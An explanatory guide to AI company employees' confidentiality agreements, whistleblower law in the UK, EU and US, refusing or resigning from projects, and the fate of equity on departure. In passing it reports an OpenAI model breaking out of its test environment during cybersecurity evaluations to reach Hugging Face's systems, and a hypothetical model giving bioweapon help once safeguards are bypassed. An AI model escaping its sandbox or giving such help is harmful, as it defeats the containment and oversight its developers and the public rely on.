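# Resigning from an AI company and speaking out: whistleblower rights and the limits of non-disclosure agreements

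## What does an AI company employee promise to keep secret, and what is whistleblowing?

People who work at AI companies learn things that outsiders cannot check, such as what a model did in testing, which tests the company left out, and what managers knew when they approved a release. Some come to object to the work and may want to leave, keep the shares they have earned, and tell a regulator or the public what they saw. Trade secret law restricts what they may reveal, and so do contracts, usually through a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which is a contract or clause that forbids a person to reveal specified information. But whistleblower law protects people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing through certain channels, in some cases even if they promised secrecy.

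The subject drew wide attention in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn". According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

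Suppose a researcher works in London for the UK subsidiary of a Californian AI company. The researcher learns that the company skipped a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model could give real help with, for example, building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The company's engineers now use the model every day, though it has not been released to customers. A colleague in Dublin also knows this. Both employees hold shares and options in the Californian parent. It is unclear whether any law required the test, and much depends on the answer.

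### The documents an employee signs

The employment contract covers pay, hours and duties. Most UK employers adapt a standard contract for each employee, according to *Overview of UK employment law* by the law firm CMS, and the law also requires them to provide a written statement of certain minimum terms. Under English law, employees owe their employer loyalty while the job lasts, even if the contract doesn't mention it, and leaking confidential information breaches that duty. Most of the contract's obligations end with the job, but the duty of confidentiality usually continues.

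American AI companies tend to put the confidentiality clause in a separate agreement, together with an invention assignment. The version used by Elon Musk's xAI became public when the company sued a former engineer. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), all employees sign it as a condition of employment. It covers trade secrets, code, data, ideas, know-how and any other non-public information that would help a competitor against xAI. Employees may disclose this information only if their work requires it or a company officer agrees. The duty applies "during and after" employment, and the terms xAI quotes include no expiry date.

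Anthropic asks for less in its *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026), which excludes information that is public, that the contractor already knew, or that the contractor got legitimately from someone else. The confidentiality clause expires five years after the agreement takes effect unless the parties renew it in writing. Because these terms are for contractors, they are weak evidence of what Anthropic's employees sign, but they show that a frontier developer can accept a time limit on confidentiality.

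An invention assignment transfers to the company whatever the worker creates on the job. It does not forbid speech, but it affects anyone gathering evidence. Anthropic's contractor terms permanently assign "original works of authorship" as well as inventions. Under wording like that, a memo by the London researcher about the skipped test would probably belong to the company. The xAI agreement also requires employees to return all confidential material when they leave, delete copies from personal devices, and give the company access to those devices to verify the deletion. If xAI asks, they must sign a certificate confirming that they have done all this.

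Courts can enforce such terms quickly. xAI alleged that its engineer had copied confidential files to a personal system and accepted a job at OpenAI. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), issued five days after xAI sued, required the engineer to surrender personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days of forensic examination. It also barred the engineer from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI confirmed that the engineer no longer had the files. The order was temporary, and the case concerned a move to a rival rather than a warning to the public. Still, a company has a much easier case against an employee who takes documents than against one who only expresses an opinion.

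An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Job applicants accept OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting their application. It covers claims about whistleblowing and about retaliation, meaning harm done to someone because they made a report, even after the job ends. A single arbitrator decides each case, normally in San Francisco, and an award in one employee's case does not bind anyone in another's. People can still report to government agencies. The agreement names only American agencies, though its wording is general. The clause takes away the option of a hearing in open court, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that companies use such clauses to keep disputes out of view.

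The share plan matters because so much of the pay at these companies is equity. An employee may receive shares or options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Using that right is called exercising the option. Vesting means that the shares or options become the employee's own over time, and it normally stops on the last day of work. A leaver clause decides what happens to a person's equity according to how and why they leave. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Holders often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell to the company or to investors it has chosen.

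A share plan can keep people quiet even without a secrecy term, because the company decides when holders can sell and who may take part. According to xAI's complaint, the company arranged for the purchase of more than $4.7 million of the engineer's shares in June 2025. In July it arranged a further $2.2 million sale at the engineer's request, because it valued the engineer's contributions and wanted to retain them. Sayidali and colleagues say this control gives companies enormous leverage. It lasts as long as the person holds unsold shares, which can be years after they leave.

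The exit agreement comes last. It is a contract that the company offers to a departing employee, often giving money or other benefits in return for promises such as silence. It usually contains a release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the company, and may contain a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Such promises can last for life. OpenAI (2024) required departing employees to sign a release with a lifelong promise of this kind if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, but backed down after press coverage.

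### Trade secrets, confidential facts, public facts and opinions

These documents use "confidential" loosely, but the law is more precise. Under the UK's Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, information is a trade secret if people in the relevant field do not generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The first chapter of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive contains the same test, so the same definition applies to the London researcher and the Dublin colleague.

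Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, easily qualify as trade secrets. Companies claim much more. xAI asserts in its complaint that trade secrets protect nearly all of its developments, and its later case against OpenAI extends the claim to product roadmaps and "confidential performance metrics", according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden in *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. These are a litigant's assertions, not a court's findings, but a company that treats performance metrics as trade secrets will presumably treat safety test results the same way. The fact that nobody ran a test is a harder case, because keeping it secret has no obvious commercial value beyond sparing the company embarrassment. Even if that fact isn't a trade secret, a contract as broad as xAI's would very likely cover it, since a rival could use it to win customers.

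English judges have long recognised a middle category between trade secrets and public facts. In the leading case, *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1984), a sales manager left a firm that marketed fresh chicken and set up a similar business. His old contract did not restrict his use of what he had learned there. Goulding J held that an employee may always use trivial or publicly accessible information, but may never use an employer's specific trade secrets for anyone else's benefit. Confidential information that has become part of the employee's own skill and knowledge falls in between. The employee must keep it secret during the job but may use it to compete afterwards. Goulding J thought an employer could still protect this middle category with a reasonable non-compete clause. The case summary *Nature of Confidentiality in Information* explains that the Court of Appeal disagreed, and would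 enforce such a clause only where the employer reasonably needs it to protect a trade secret or to stop a leaver from exploiting personal influence over customers.

The EU directive similarly gives employers no grounds to stop people who change jobs from using skills and experience that they honestly acquired in the ordinary course of their work.

*Faccenda* only partly fits the London researcher's position. The manager in that case wanted to use what he knew, not publish it, and he had signed no confidentiality term covering the period after his job. An AI researcher usually has signed one, and how far a court will enforce it is a separate question. The categories from *Faccenda* still help to sort what the researcher might want to tell people.

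| What the researcher might tell the public | Kind of information | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| "I resigned because I don't trust this company with more powerful models." | Opinion | A non-disparagement clause, if the researcher signed one |
| The company's published policy promises a test before each new model goes into use. | Public fact | The same clause; confidentiality terms do not normally reach public facts |
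| The company skipped the test for this model. | Confidential fact | The confidentiality clause, and perhaps trade secret law |
| The test questions, and how earlier models answered them | Probably a trade secret | The confidentiality clause and trade secret law |

Someone who has signed no non-disparagement clause can therefore resign, announce it and give general reasons without relying on whistleblower law, though defamation law still applies. But they can easily reveal confidential information by accident. "I no longer believe the company tests its models before using them" is phrased as an opinion, but coming from a member of the testing team, it reveals most of the secret. To disclose the skipped test outright, the researcher needs either the company's permission or a law that overrides the promise of confidentiality.

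### Whistleblowing and its three routes

The UK government's guidance *Whistleblowing* (April 2026) defines whistleblowing as a worker reporting wrongdoing in the public interest. If the report meets the legal conditions, it is a protected disclosure, and the employer may not dismiss the worker or treat them badly for making it. The European Commission's *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* describes a person who reports breaches of EU law that harm the public interest, having learned of them through work for an organisation or contact with it. Under both definitions, the person must report something specific, so a general warning about where AI is heading is not whistleblowing.

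Who receives a report matters as much as what is in it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the main EU law on whistleblowing, distinguishes internal reporting within the organisation, external reporting to a competent authority, and public disclosure. British law has close counterparts. A worker can report to the employer, to a prescribed person (a regulator or other body that UK law names to receive whistleblowers' reports), or to a third party such as a newspaper.

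Disclosures to a wider audience must meet stricter conditions. Under the UK guidance, a worker who goes to a prescribed person must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true. A worker who goes to the press or posts on social media must also not act for personal gain, must behave reasonably in the circumstances, and must fit one of a short list of situations, such as having already reported much the same information to the employer or a prescribed person. The directive encourages people to report internally first where that is safe and likely to work, but lets them go straight to an authority.

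In November 2025 the EU launched a dedicated tool for anonymously reporting violations of its AI Act. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) welcomes the tool as a milestone but cautions that it is still unproven in practice. The article also gives an example of a question that only an insider's evidence could settle. When journalists reported disturbing behaviour by Meta's chatbot, outsiders could attribute it to a glitch. Reuters then obtained an internal document showing that Meta's rules permitted "sensual" chats with children, and that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved those rules.

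### Why AI risks fit badly with laws about lawbreaking

Most whistleblower laws were written to protect employees who report their employer's lawbreaking to the authorities. California's general statute, which covers staff at most of the leading American developers, still works that way. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, gives a hypothetical example. A company's internal tests show that its model can give extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon if the user makes a little effort to get past its safeguards, and the company releases the model anyway. The statute would not protect an employee who alerted the government unless the release broke a law or regulation. California has since passed a separate act, SB 53, for catastrophic AI risks.

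Sayidali and colleagues raise the same problem with a real incident. During cybersecurity evaluations, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether American law would have protected that employee.

European law is less rigid. The directive defines a breach as anything unlawful in the areas of EU law it covers, or conduct that defeats the object or purpose of the rules in those areas. The UK's *Employment Rights Act 1996* lists danger to "the health or safety of any individual" as a separate ground from crime and other lawbreaking, and includes danger that is likely but has not yet occurred.

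Even so, the skipped test is an awkward fit. Neither the London researcher nor anyone else knows whether the model is dangerous, because the test that might have revealed it never took place. The researcher can report only that the company lacks this information, and a tribunal would have to decide whether it was reasonable to infer from this that someone's safety was likely to be at risk. If a statute had required the test, the researcher could simply report that the company had failed to perform a specific legal duty.

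LawAI gives good reasons not to protect every disclosure about a frontier model. With blanket protection, a company could obtain a rival's model weights simply by hiring someone who had access to them, and public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. These objections are strongest against publication and the disclosure of technical detail, and much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator that a test did not take place.

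### One job, several countries' laws

The pair's documents may fall under different legal systems. The London researcher's employer is a British company, but the shares are in its Californian parent, and American law will probably govern the share plan. The confidentiality agreement may be the parent's standard form, with a clause that sends disputes to arbitration in San Francisco.

Choosing foreign law in a contract does not by itself remove British protection. Under section 204 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, it does not matter whether UK law or another law governs a person's employment. Section 203 voids any term that purports to exclude the Act or, with some exceptions, to stop a person from bringing a claim under it to an employment tribunal. An arbitration clause drafted in California therefore cannot, on its own, stop a London whistleblower from taking a claim to the tribunal.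 The Dublin colleague relies instead on the Irish law that implements the EU directive, which may set different conditions for the same report.

The split between countries matters most for equity. A tribunal in London can rule on what the British employer did to the researcher, but the parent company in California would decide whether to leave a former employee out of the next tender offer, under a plan that the British subsidiary did not write.

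## How can an employee who objects to a project refuse, resign or threaten to leave?

If a manager asks the London researcher to keep developing the model whose dangerous-capability test the company skipped, the researcher could request a move to another team rather than quit immediately. A move would let them keep their salary and continue vesting. English law gives no general right to a transfer, but a written request leaves a dated record of the objection. If the company later dismisses the researcher for refusing the work, a tribunal will probably ask whether the company considered giving them other work.

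### Refusing the work

An employee in England must obey lawful and reasonable instructions that fall within the contract, and refusing one is usually misconduct. That duty does not extend to dishonesty. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a driver refused to accept his manager's false entries in the fuel records, and the court held that his dismissal was unfair. A researcher told to sign off a test that nobody ran could rely on the same principle. It is less likely to protect a researcher who refuses to work on an untested model, because that work is probably lawful.

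The Employment Rights Act 1996 also protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from a danger that they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. They need no minimum length of service. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook food that he thought unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals, held that "other persons" includes the public. This case is closer to an AI researcher's refusal than most safety cases, since the people at risk were customers. But the researcher would find it harder to show that the danger was imminent. Bad food may be eaten within the hour, whereas a model that could help someone build a weapon harms nobody until a user gets access to it, obtains the help and acts on it. The researcher's case would be stronger if the release were days away, or if the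 model had already broken into someone else's systems.

An objection of conscience falls under the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination because of religion or philosophical belief. The leading case is *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which a property company's head of sustainability said he had lost his job because of his views on climate change. The appeal tribunal held that such views could qualify as a philosophical belief. The belief must be genuinely held, concern a weighty aspect of human life, be cogent and serious, and deserve respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than "an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information available".

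That last condition might defeat a claim by an employee who objects to an AI project. It comes from *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), in which a magistrate did not want to hear cases that might place children with same-sex couples. He said the research on such placements was inadequate, and the appeal tribunal treated this as a view about evidence. A researcher who refuses to work on a model because nobody has tested it seems to be making a similar objection, and would presumably drop it if testing found no problems.

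But Nicholson's belief also rested on science. He thought humanity was heading for catastrophic climate change and that everyone therefore had a moral duty to live in a way that helped prevent it. Someone who holds an equivalent belief about AI, and arranges their life around it, has a decent argument under *Grainger*.

Even a protected belief does not guarantee a right to refuse work. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in Islington, would not conduct civil partnerships because of her Christian faith. Nobody disputed that her faith was protected, but she lost in the Court of Appeal in 2009 and in the European Court of Human Rights in 2013 because the council had a legitimate reason to require all its registrars to serve same-sex couples. An AI company would also have to justify requiring an objecting employee to work on a project. That would be harder for a company with hundreds of engineers who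 could take over the task than for a small team with one specialist.

EU law also gives objectors only partial protection. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises conscientious objection, but only in accordance with national laws. The Employment Equality Directive bans discrimination over religion or belief. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "belief" to include philosophical beliefs but not political ones. Ireland's equality legislation refers to religious belief, background and outlook, so the Dublin colleague may have a weaker claim than the researcher in London.

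A 1989 decision by Germany's Federal Labour Court offers a close parallel for AI researchers who object to a project. Doctors at a drug company had refused to work on an anti-nausea medicine after learning that the company saw a use for it among soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns tasks, but may dismiss the objector if it has no other suitable work.

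### Petitions and unions

A petition spreads the risk among many people and shows management how common the objection is. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). British law has no special protection for signing such a letter, but it forbids employers to punish people for taking part in a union's activities at an appropriate time. Employees are therefore probably safer issuing the same text as a union document than posting it in the company chat.

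In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over defence work. The Employment Rights Act 2025 should make union recruitment easier by giving unions new rights of access to workplaces and requiring employers to tell workers that they may join a union. Forsters' *Employment Rights Act implementation* dates both changes to 30 October 2026.

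A strike against a project is legally riskier, because a union is immune from being sued only in a "trade dispute", which must mainly concern matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal said this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. AI staff could likewise demand a contractual right to decline military work or work on untested models, and hold a strike ballot if the company refuses.

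### Resigning under a UK contract

If none of this works, the researcher can resign without giving a reason or getting the employer's consent. The statutory minimum is one week's notice after a month in the job, but contracts for senior technical staff often require three months or more. The resignation letter should clearly state the last day, because an employee cannot withdraw a resignation unless the employer agrees.

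The employer may then put the researcher on garden leave, which means they stay at home on full pay until their notice runs out. CMS's *Guide to restrictive covenants and garden leave* explains that employers use it mainly for senior executives and for people with confidential information or important relationships with customers and colleagues. Someone on garden leave is still an employee and still owes the duty of loyalty. If they publicly attack the company during this period, it may dismiss them for misconduct. A person who wants to explain their resignation on social media is generally safer waiting until the job has ended.

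Garden leave can also be expensive for the employee. Slaughter and May, a law firm, advises employers to check that their share plans allow vesting to stop when someone gives notice, since employment might continue for another 12 months.

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a fixed period after leaving. UK courts enforce it if it is a reasonable way to protect the employer's legitimate business interests. California has banned such clauses. TechSpot, citing former DeepMind staff who spoke to *Business Insider*, reports that the company often imposes six-month non-competes on individual contributors to projects such as its Gemini models, and up to a year on senior researchers. A typical non-compete does not restrict what anyone says, and would not normally stop a researcher from joining a university, a charity or a regulator. It mainly hurts people who object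 to one developer and want to do the same work at a more careful one.

On 9 October 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation so that non-competes would no longer be "a barrier to hiring" for start-ups and growing firms, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Reforming non-compete clauses* (2026). The options in an earlier government paper, *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), range from a limit on length to a complete ban. Crossland reports that the government also asked whether reform should cover equity award documents. This matters to AI staff because a ban confined to employment contracts would let a company put the same restriction in its share plan.

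Ministers have not said which option they prefer. On the day of the speech, Crane (2026) noted in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* that it gave no detail of any mechanism. In the Budget later that month, the government promised only to say more in early 2027. Existing non-compete clauses therefore remain enforceable for now.

Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that reform might also push employers towards longer garden leave. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian-language news report, says that 20 founders signed an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave from Inherent Labs, a start-up set up by former DeepMind staff. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will look at long notice periods too, so it seems aware of the risk. For an objector, garden leave is at least paid, unlike many non-competes.

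Keeping a copy of the testing records would expose the researcher to the kind of claim that xAI brought against its engineer. There are safer ways to get evidence. In a later tribunal case, the researcher can ask the judge to order the company to hand over relevant records. Data protection law also lets people request their own personal data, which can include emails about them.

The company may offer an exit agreement. The researcher can decline it and is still owed wages and pay for unused holiday. A private settlement of statutory employment claims is valid only if an independent adviser, such as a lawyer or a certified union official, has advised the employee on what the terms mean. A form handed over on the last afternoon, to be signed by Monday, will not usually meet that condition.

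### Constructive dismissal

Normally, someone who resigns cannot claim unfair dismissal, because they were not dismissed. Constructive dismissal is the exception. Under the test in *Western Excavating v Sharp* (1977), the employer must have committed a breach that goes to the root of the contract, and the employee must resign because of it without waiting so long that they appear to have accepted it.

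A company clearly breaks an employee's contract if it cuts their pay or orders them to mislead a regulator. It is much harder to argue that the company broke the contract by building something dangerous. The best authority for that argument is *Malik v BCCI* (1997), which concerned a bank used for massive fraud. Two former employees who had nothing to do with the fraud said that their association with the bank had made them unemployable. The House of Lords held that an employer who runs a corrupt and dishonest business can breach its duty of trust and confidence to innocent staff.

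The London researcher could invoke *Malik* if the company had told customers or the government that it tested every model, since the skipped test would then be part of a deception. Without such a lie, the researcher only disagrees with the company about how much risk is acceptable, which a tribunal would probably see as a reason to leave, not a breach of contract. The claim is stronger if managers respond to the objection by demoting the researcher or shutting them out of meetings.

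Several rules on these claims have just changed or are about to:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for most tribunal claims | Three months | Six months, for events on or after 1 October 2026 |
| Service needed for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim | Two years | Six months, for dismissals from 1 January 2027 |
| Compensation for financial loss | The lower of a year's pay and a fixed maximum | No cap, from January 2027 |

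CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026) confirms the longer time limit, and Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* adds that it applies to breach of contract claims in Scotland from 9 November. The government's timetable, *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), lists the January changes. The end of the cap matters a great deal for AI researchers because many earn several times the old maximum.

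These dates create an awkward choice for someone with, say, a year's service who has a good claim in December 2026. They can claim ordinary unfair dismissal only if the dismissal takes place in January or later, but staying on for those few weeks lets the employer argue that they accepted the breach. A written protest helps to counter that argument, though an hour of a lawyer's time is worth paying for on this point. Dismissals for whistleblowing are exempt from both the service requirement and the cap.

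Even a good claim will take years, so an employee who resigns can't count on compensation to replace their salary soon. Tribunals have a record backlog of 70,000 single claims and are listing some hearings for 2029, according to *Employment Tribunal Backlog Reaches Record High* (Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors, 2026).

### Threatening to leave together

A threat to resign is lawful if the employee would give proper notice, but a threat from one person rarely has much influence. The industry's two best-known collective protests each achieved their immediate aim, but in different ways.

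Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google employees learned in early 2018 that their company was involved. The OpenAI letter came after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023.

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 3,000 at first and about 4,000 later, from a workforce of some 85,000 | More than 700 of about 770 |
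| Demand | Cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war | The board should resign and reinstate Altman |
| Threat | None in the letter, though about a dozen people resigned | Signatories might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs |
| Outcome | Google let the contract expire in 2019 and published principles that ruled out weapons | Altman returned within days and most of the board left |

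OpenAI's staff had far more bargaining power. Almost all of them signed, they could move straight to new jobs, and the company would have been worth very little without them. Many also stood to lose the money from a planned share sale if the company collapsed. Most objectors to a project have none of these advantages. The OpenAI signatories wanted to restore their chief executive, so their success is weak evidence of whether 95% of a workforce would risk their jobs to stop a profitable model.

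The Maven protest is a closer precedent for an objector. Fewer than one in 20 employees signed the protest letter, and Google still gave way, but the contract was worth little to a company of that size and the press coverage was embarrassing. The victory also didn't last, as Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

Employees in London who copied the OpenAI letter would also risk breaching their duty of loyalty by organising colleagues to move together to a competitor. In *QBE v Dymoke* (2012), a group of insurance staff had secretly planned such a move, and the High Court barred them from competing for a year. A letter in which the signatories say they will each resign is safer than one used to recruit for a rival.

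### Threatening to disclose unless a project stops

If the researcher instead tells a manager, "Cancel this project or I'll take the test records to a newspaper," the threat is far riskier than a threat to resign, under both employment and criminal law.

The whistleblowing sections of the Employment Rights Act protect a worker who "has made" a protected disclosure, but do not mention someone who plans to make one. By contrast, the Act's safety rules protect an employee who "proposed to take" steps against a danger, and the Equality Act covers people whom an employer punishes because it believes they may bring a discrimination claim. A court could infer that Parliament deliberately left planned disclosures out of the whistleblowing rules.

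In *Bilsbrough v Berry Marketing Services* (2019), an employment tribunal took the more generous view that the Act protects workers who are considering a disclosure. The employee had looked into reporting a data security problem to the regulator, and the tribunal relied on the right to freedom of expression. The reasoning is attractive, since employers would otherwise have an incentive to sack people before they could report, but other tribunals don't have to follow the decision.

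The researcher can avoid most of this uncertainty by first reporting the facts to the employer, because an internal report can itself be a protected disclosure. Even then, the company may say it dismissed the researcher for the threats, not the report. It could also ask a court for an injunction to prevent the leak, and a written threat would be its best evidence.

The criminal risk comes from section 21 of the Theft Act 1968, which defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. A threat to publish true information can count as menaces. Gain and loss refer only to money and other property. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that they have reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to back it up.

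A demand to cancel the project is not a demand for money, but cancellation could cost the company a lot, and a prosecutor might argue that the researcher intended this loss. The argument has worked against campaigners who wanted nothing for themselves. In 2009 a judge jailed leaders of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a group that tried to close an animal-testing company, for conspiracy to blackmail. Their methods included hoax bombs and threats of violence, so the case is very different from a letter to a regulator. A researcher who sincerely thinks that the threat is proper also has a defence. Prosecution seems unlikely, but a company's lawyers can raise the possibility when the researcher is frightened and short of money.

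The legal risk rises sharply if the researcher asks for a personal benefit. Saying "Let me keep my unvested shares or I'll call a journalist" comes close to textbook blackmail. It also undermines any later claim to have acted in the public interest. If the information should be reported, the sensible course is to report it without offering to withhold it, and to leave any negotiation about money to a lawyer.

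### The resignations of 2026

Many objectors leave and say why. In February 2026, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit within about a week, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that people at the company faced constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but he described no particular decision or incident.

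Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that week and explained why in the *New York Times*. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already announced. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and that a company paid by advertisers would be tempted to exploit this. Her essay drew on her experience of the company, but readers could assess the argument without secret information.

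Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he was leaving the industry.

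The whistleblower had been at Anthropic for only four months. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Because he gave up the Anthropic shares, his warning is harder to dismiss as an attempt to raise that company's value.

Coxon mostly argued that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a less careful competitor to win if they stop, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Nolan reports that he also thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were stuck in a race.

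He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". This would not be whistleblowing in the UK or EU sense, despite the word in Mills's headline, because he reported no specific wrongdoing. The London researcher, by contrast, has one checkable fact and perhaps no general theory about the industry.

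People who had kept their jobs made some of the frankest statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

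Even the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by the blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*). The company could easily concede this because Coxon had not accused it of any particular act that it would have to admit or deny. If the London researcher said publicly that Anthropic or any other developer had skipped a named test on a named model, the company would have to answer the allegation, and its lawyers would first read the researcher's contract.

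## What happens to shares and options when an employee leaves in protest?

An employee who resigns in protest normally keeps vested equity and loses the rest, as in any other resignation. The reason for resigning usually matters less than the type of equity, the date of departure and whether anyone will buy the shares. But until May 2024, OpenAI put even vested equity at risk to get departing employees to promise lifelong silence.

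### Options, restricted stock units and profit participation units

An option is worth something only if the share price rises above the fixed price at which the holder may buy. Unvested options lapse on the last day of work. Vested options lapse if the leaver doesn't exercise them by a later deadline. Many American plans allow 90 days, because "incentive stock options" lose their favourable US tax treatment if exercised more than three months after leaving. Some companies allow several years. Employees may want to check the deadline before giving notice, since nobody has to send them a reminder.

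A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share, with no exercise price, once the employee has met certain conditions. At a listed company, the only condition is usually that the employee works there for a set period. Google DeepMind's staff receive RSUs in Alphabet, Google's listed parent, so after they leave they can sell the shares they have already received on the stock market. Private companies often also require that the company be sold or listed on a stock exchange. An employee who leaves after working for long enough keeps the units but gets no shares until the sale or listing, and may get nothing if the units expire first.

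For years, OpenAI paid its staff in profit participation units (PPUs), a claim on the company's future profits, instead of ordinary shares. Holders could cash them in only through sales that OpenAI organised. The company moved to ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025, but the dispute over its exit agreements concerned PPUs.

| Type of equity | What a leaver normally keeps | Price to pay | When UK income tax usually falls due |
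|---|---|---|---|
| Option | Vested options, often for only 90 days | The exercise price | On exercise, on the gain |
| RSU, listed company | Shares already delivered | None | On delivery |
| RSU, private company | Units that have met the time condition, until they expire | None | On delivery, after a sale or listing |
| PPU | Vested units | None | Depends on the terms |

Employees who disclose confidential information also risk losing even their vested options. Many American plans cancel these if the company dismisses the holder for "cause", which often includes a breach of confidentiality. An employee who has already exercised the options and owns the shares is usually in a stronger position.

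### The cost of leaving at different dates

Suppose the London researcher has received 4,800 units worth $100 each, or $480,000 in total. They vest at 100 a month over four years, but none vest until the researcher has worked for six months.

If the researcher left at month 4, they would keep nothing. Jacob Coxon was at this stage when he left Anthropic. At month 7, the researcher would keep 700 units, worth $70,000. At month 30, they would keep 3,000 units, worth $300,000, and give up the remaining 1,800.

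The six-month minimum gives a new employee a strong reason to put off a protest. Staying from month 5 to month 6 is worth $60,000, compared with $10,000 for each later month. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its minimum for new employees, so their equity starts to vest straight away.

Now suppose the 3,000 vested units are options with an exercise price of $10. Exercising them all costs $30,000 and produces a paper gain of $90 per option, or $270,000. If the researcher's salary already puts them in the top UK tax band, they also owe 45% of the gain, which is $121,500. They therefore need $151,500, plus any National Insurance, perhaps within 90 days, to buy shares they may be unable to sell.

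The researcher would have to sell the shares for at least $50.50 each to get this money back. If the company fails, they lose everything they paid. They usually can't reclaim the income tax either, because it was based on the shares' value on the day of exercise.

The researcher could exercise only some of the options. Exercising 1,000 would cost $50,500, including tax, and the other 2,000 would lapse. Alternatively, the researcher could exercise all 3,000, and the company could keep enough of the shares to cover the exercise price and tax. At $100 a share, it would keep 1,515, and the researcher would leave with 1,485 without paying any cash. But the company would then have to pay the tax authority itself, and few plans require it to do so for a departing employee.

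The cost of exercising options affects who can afford to leave in protest. Someone who sold shares in an earlier tender offer can pay it, but a recent recruit with the same number of options often can't.

### Selling shares before a listing

Private companies usually don't let employees transfer shares without permission. A market-data executive quoted by the Chinese finance site Jinrongjie (2026) says tender offers are the main way for staff to cash out before the company goes public.

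In its latest tender offer, completed in August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion. It had brought in outside investors such as SoftBank in earlier rounds, but Jinrongjie reports that it bought these shares itself. The previous sale, in October 2025, came to $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion.

Former employees could therefore take part in the latest sale, but that gives them no right to join the next one. A company can also exclude people through conditions that look neutral. If an offer covers only units that vested at least two years ago, the researcher in the example above who leaves at month 30 with 3,000 vested units could sell only the 600 that vested at month 6.

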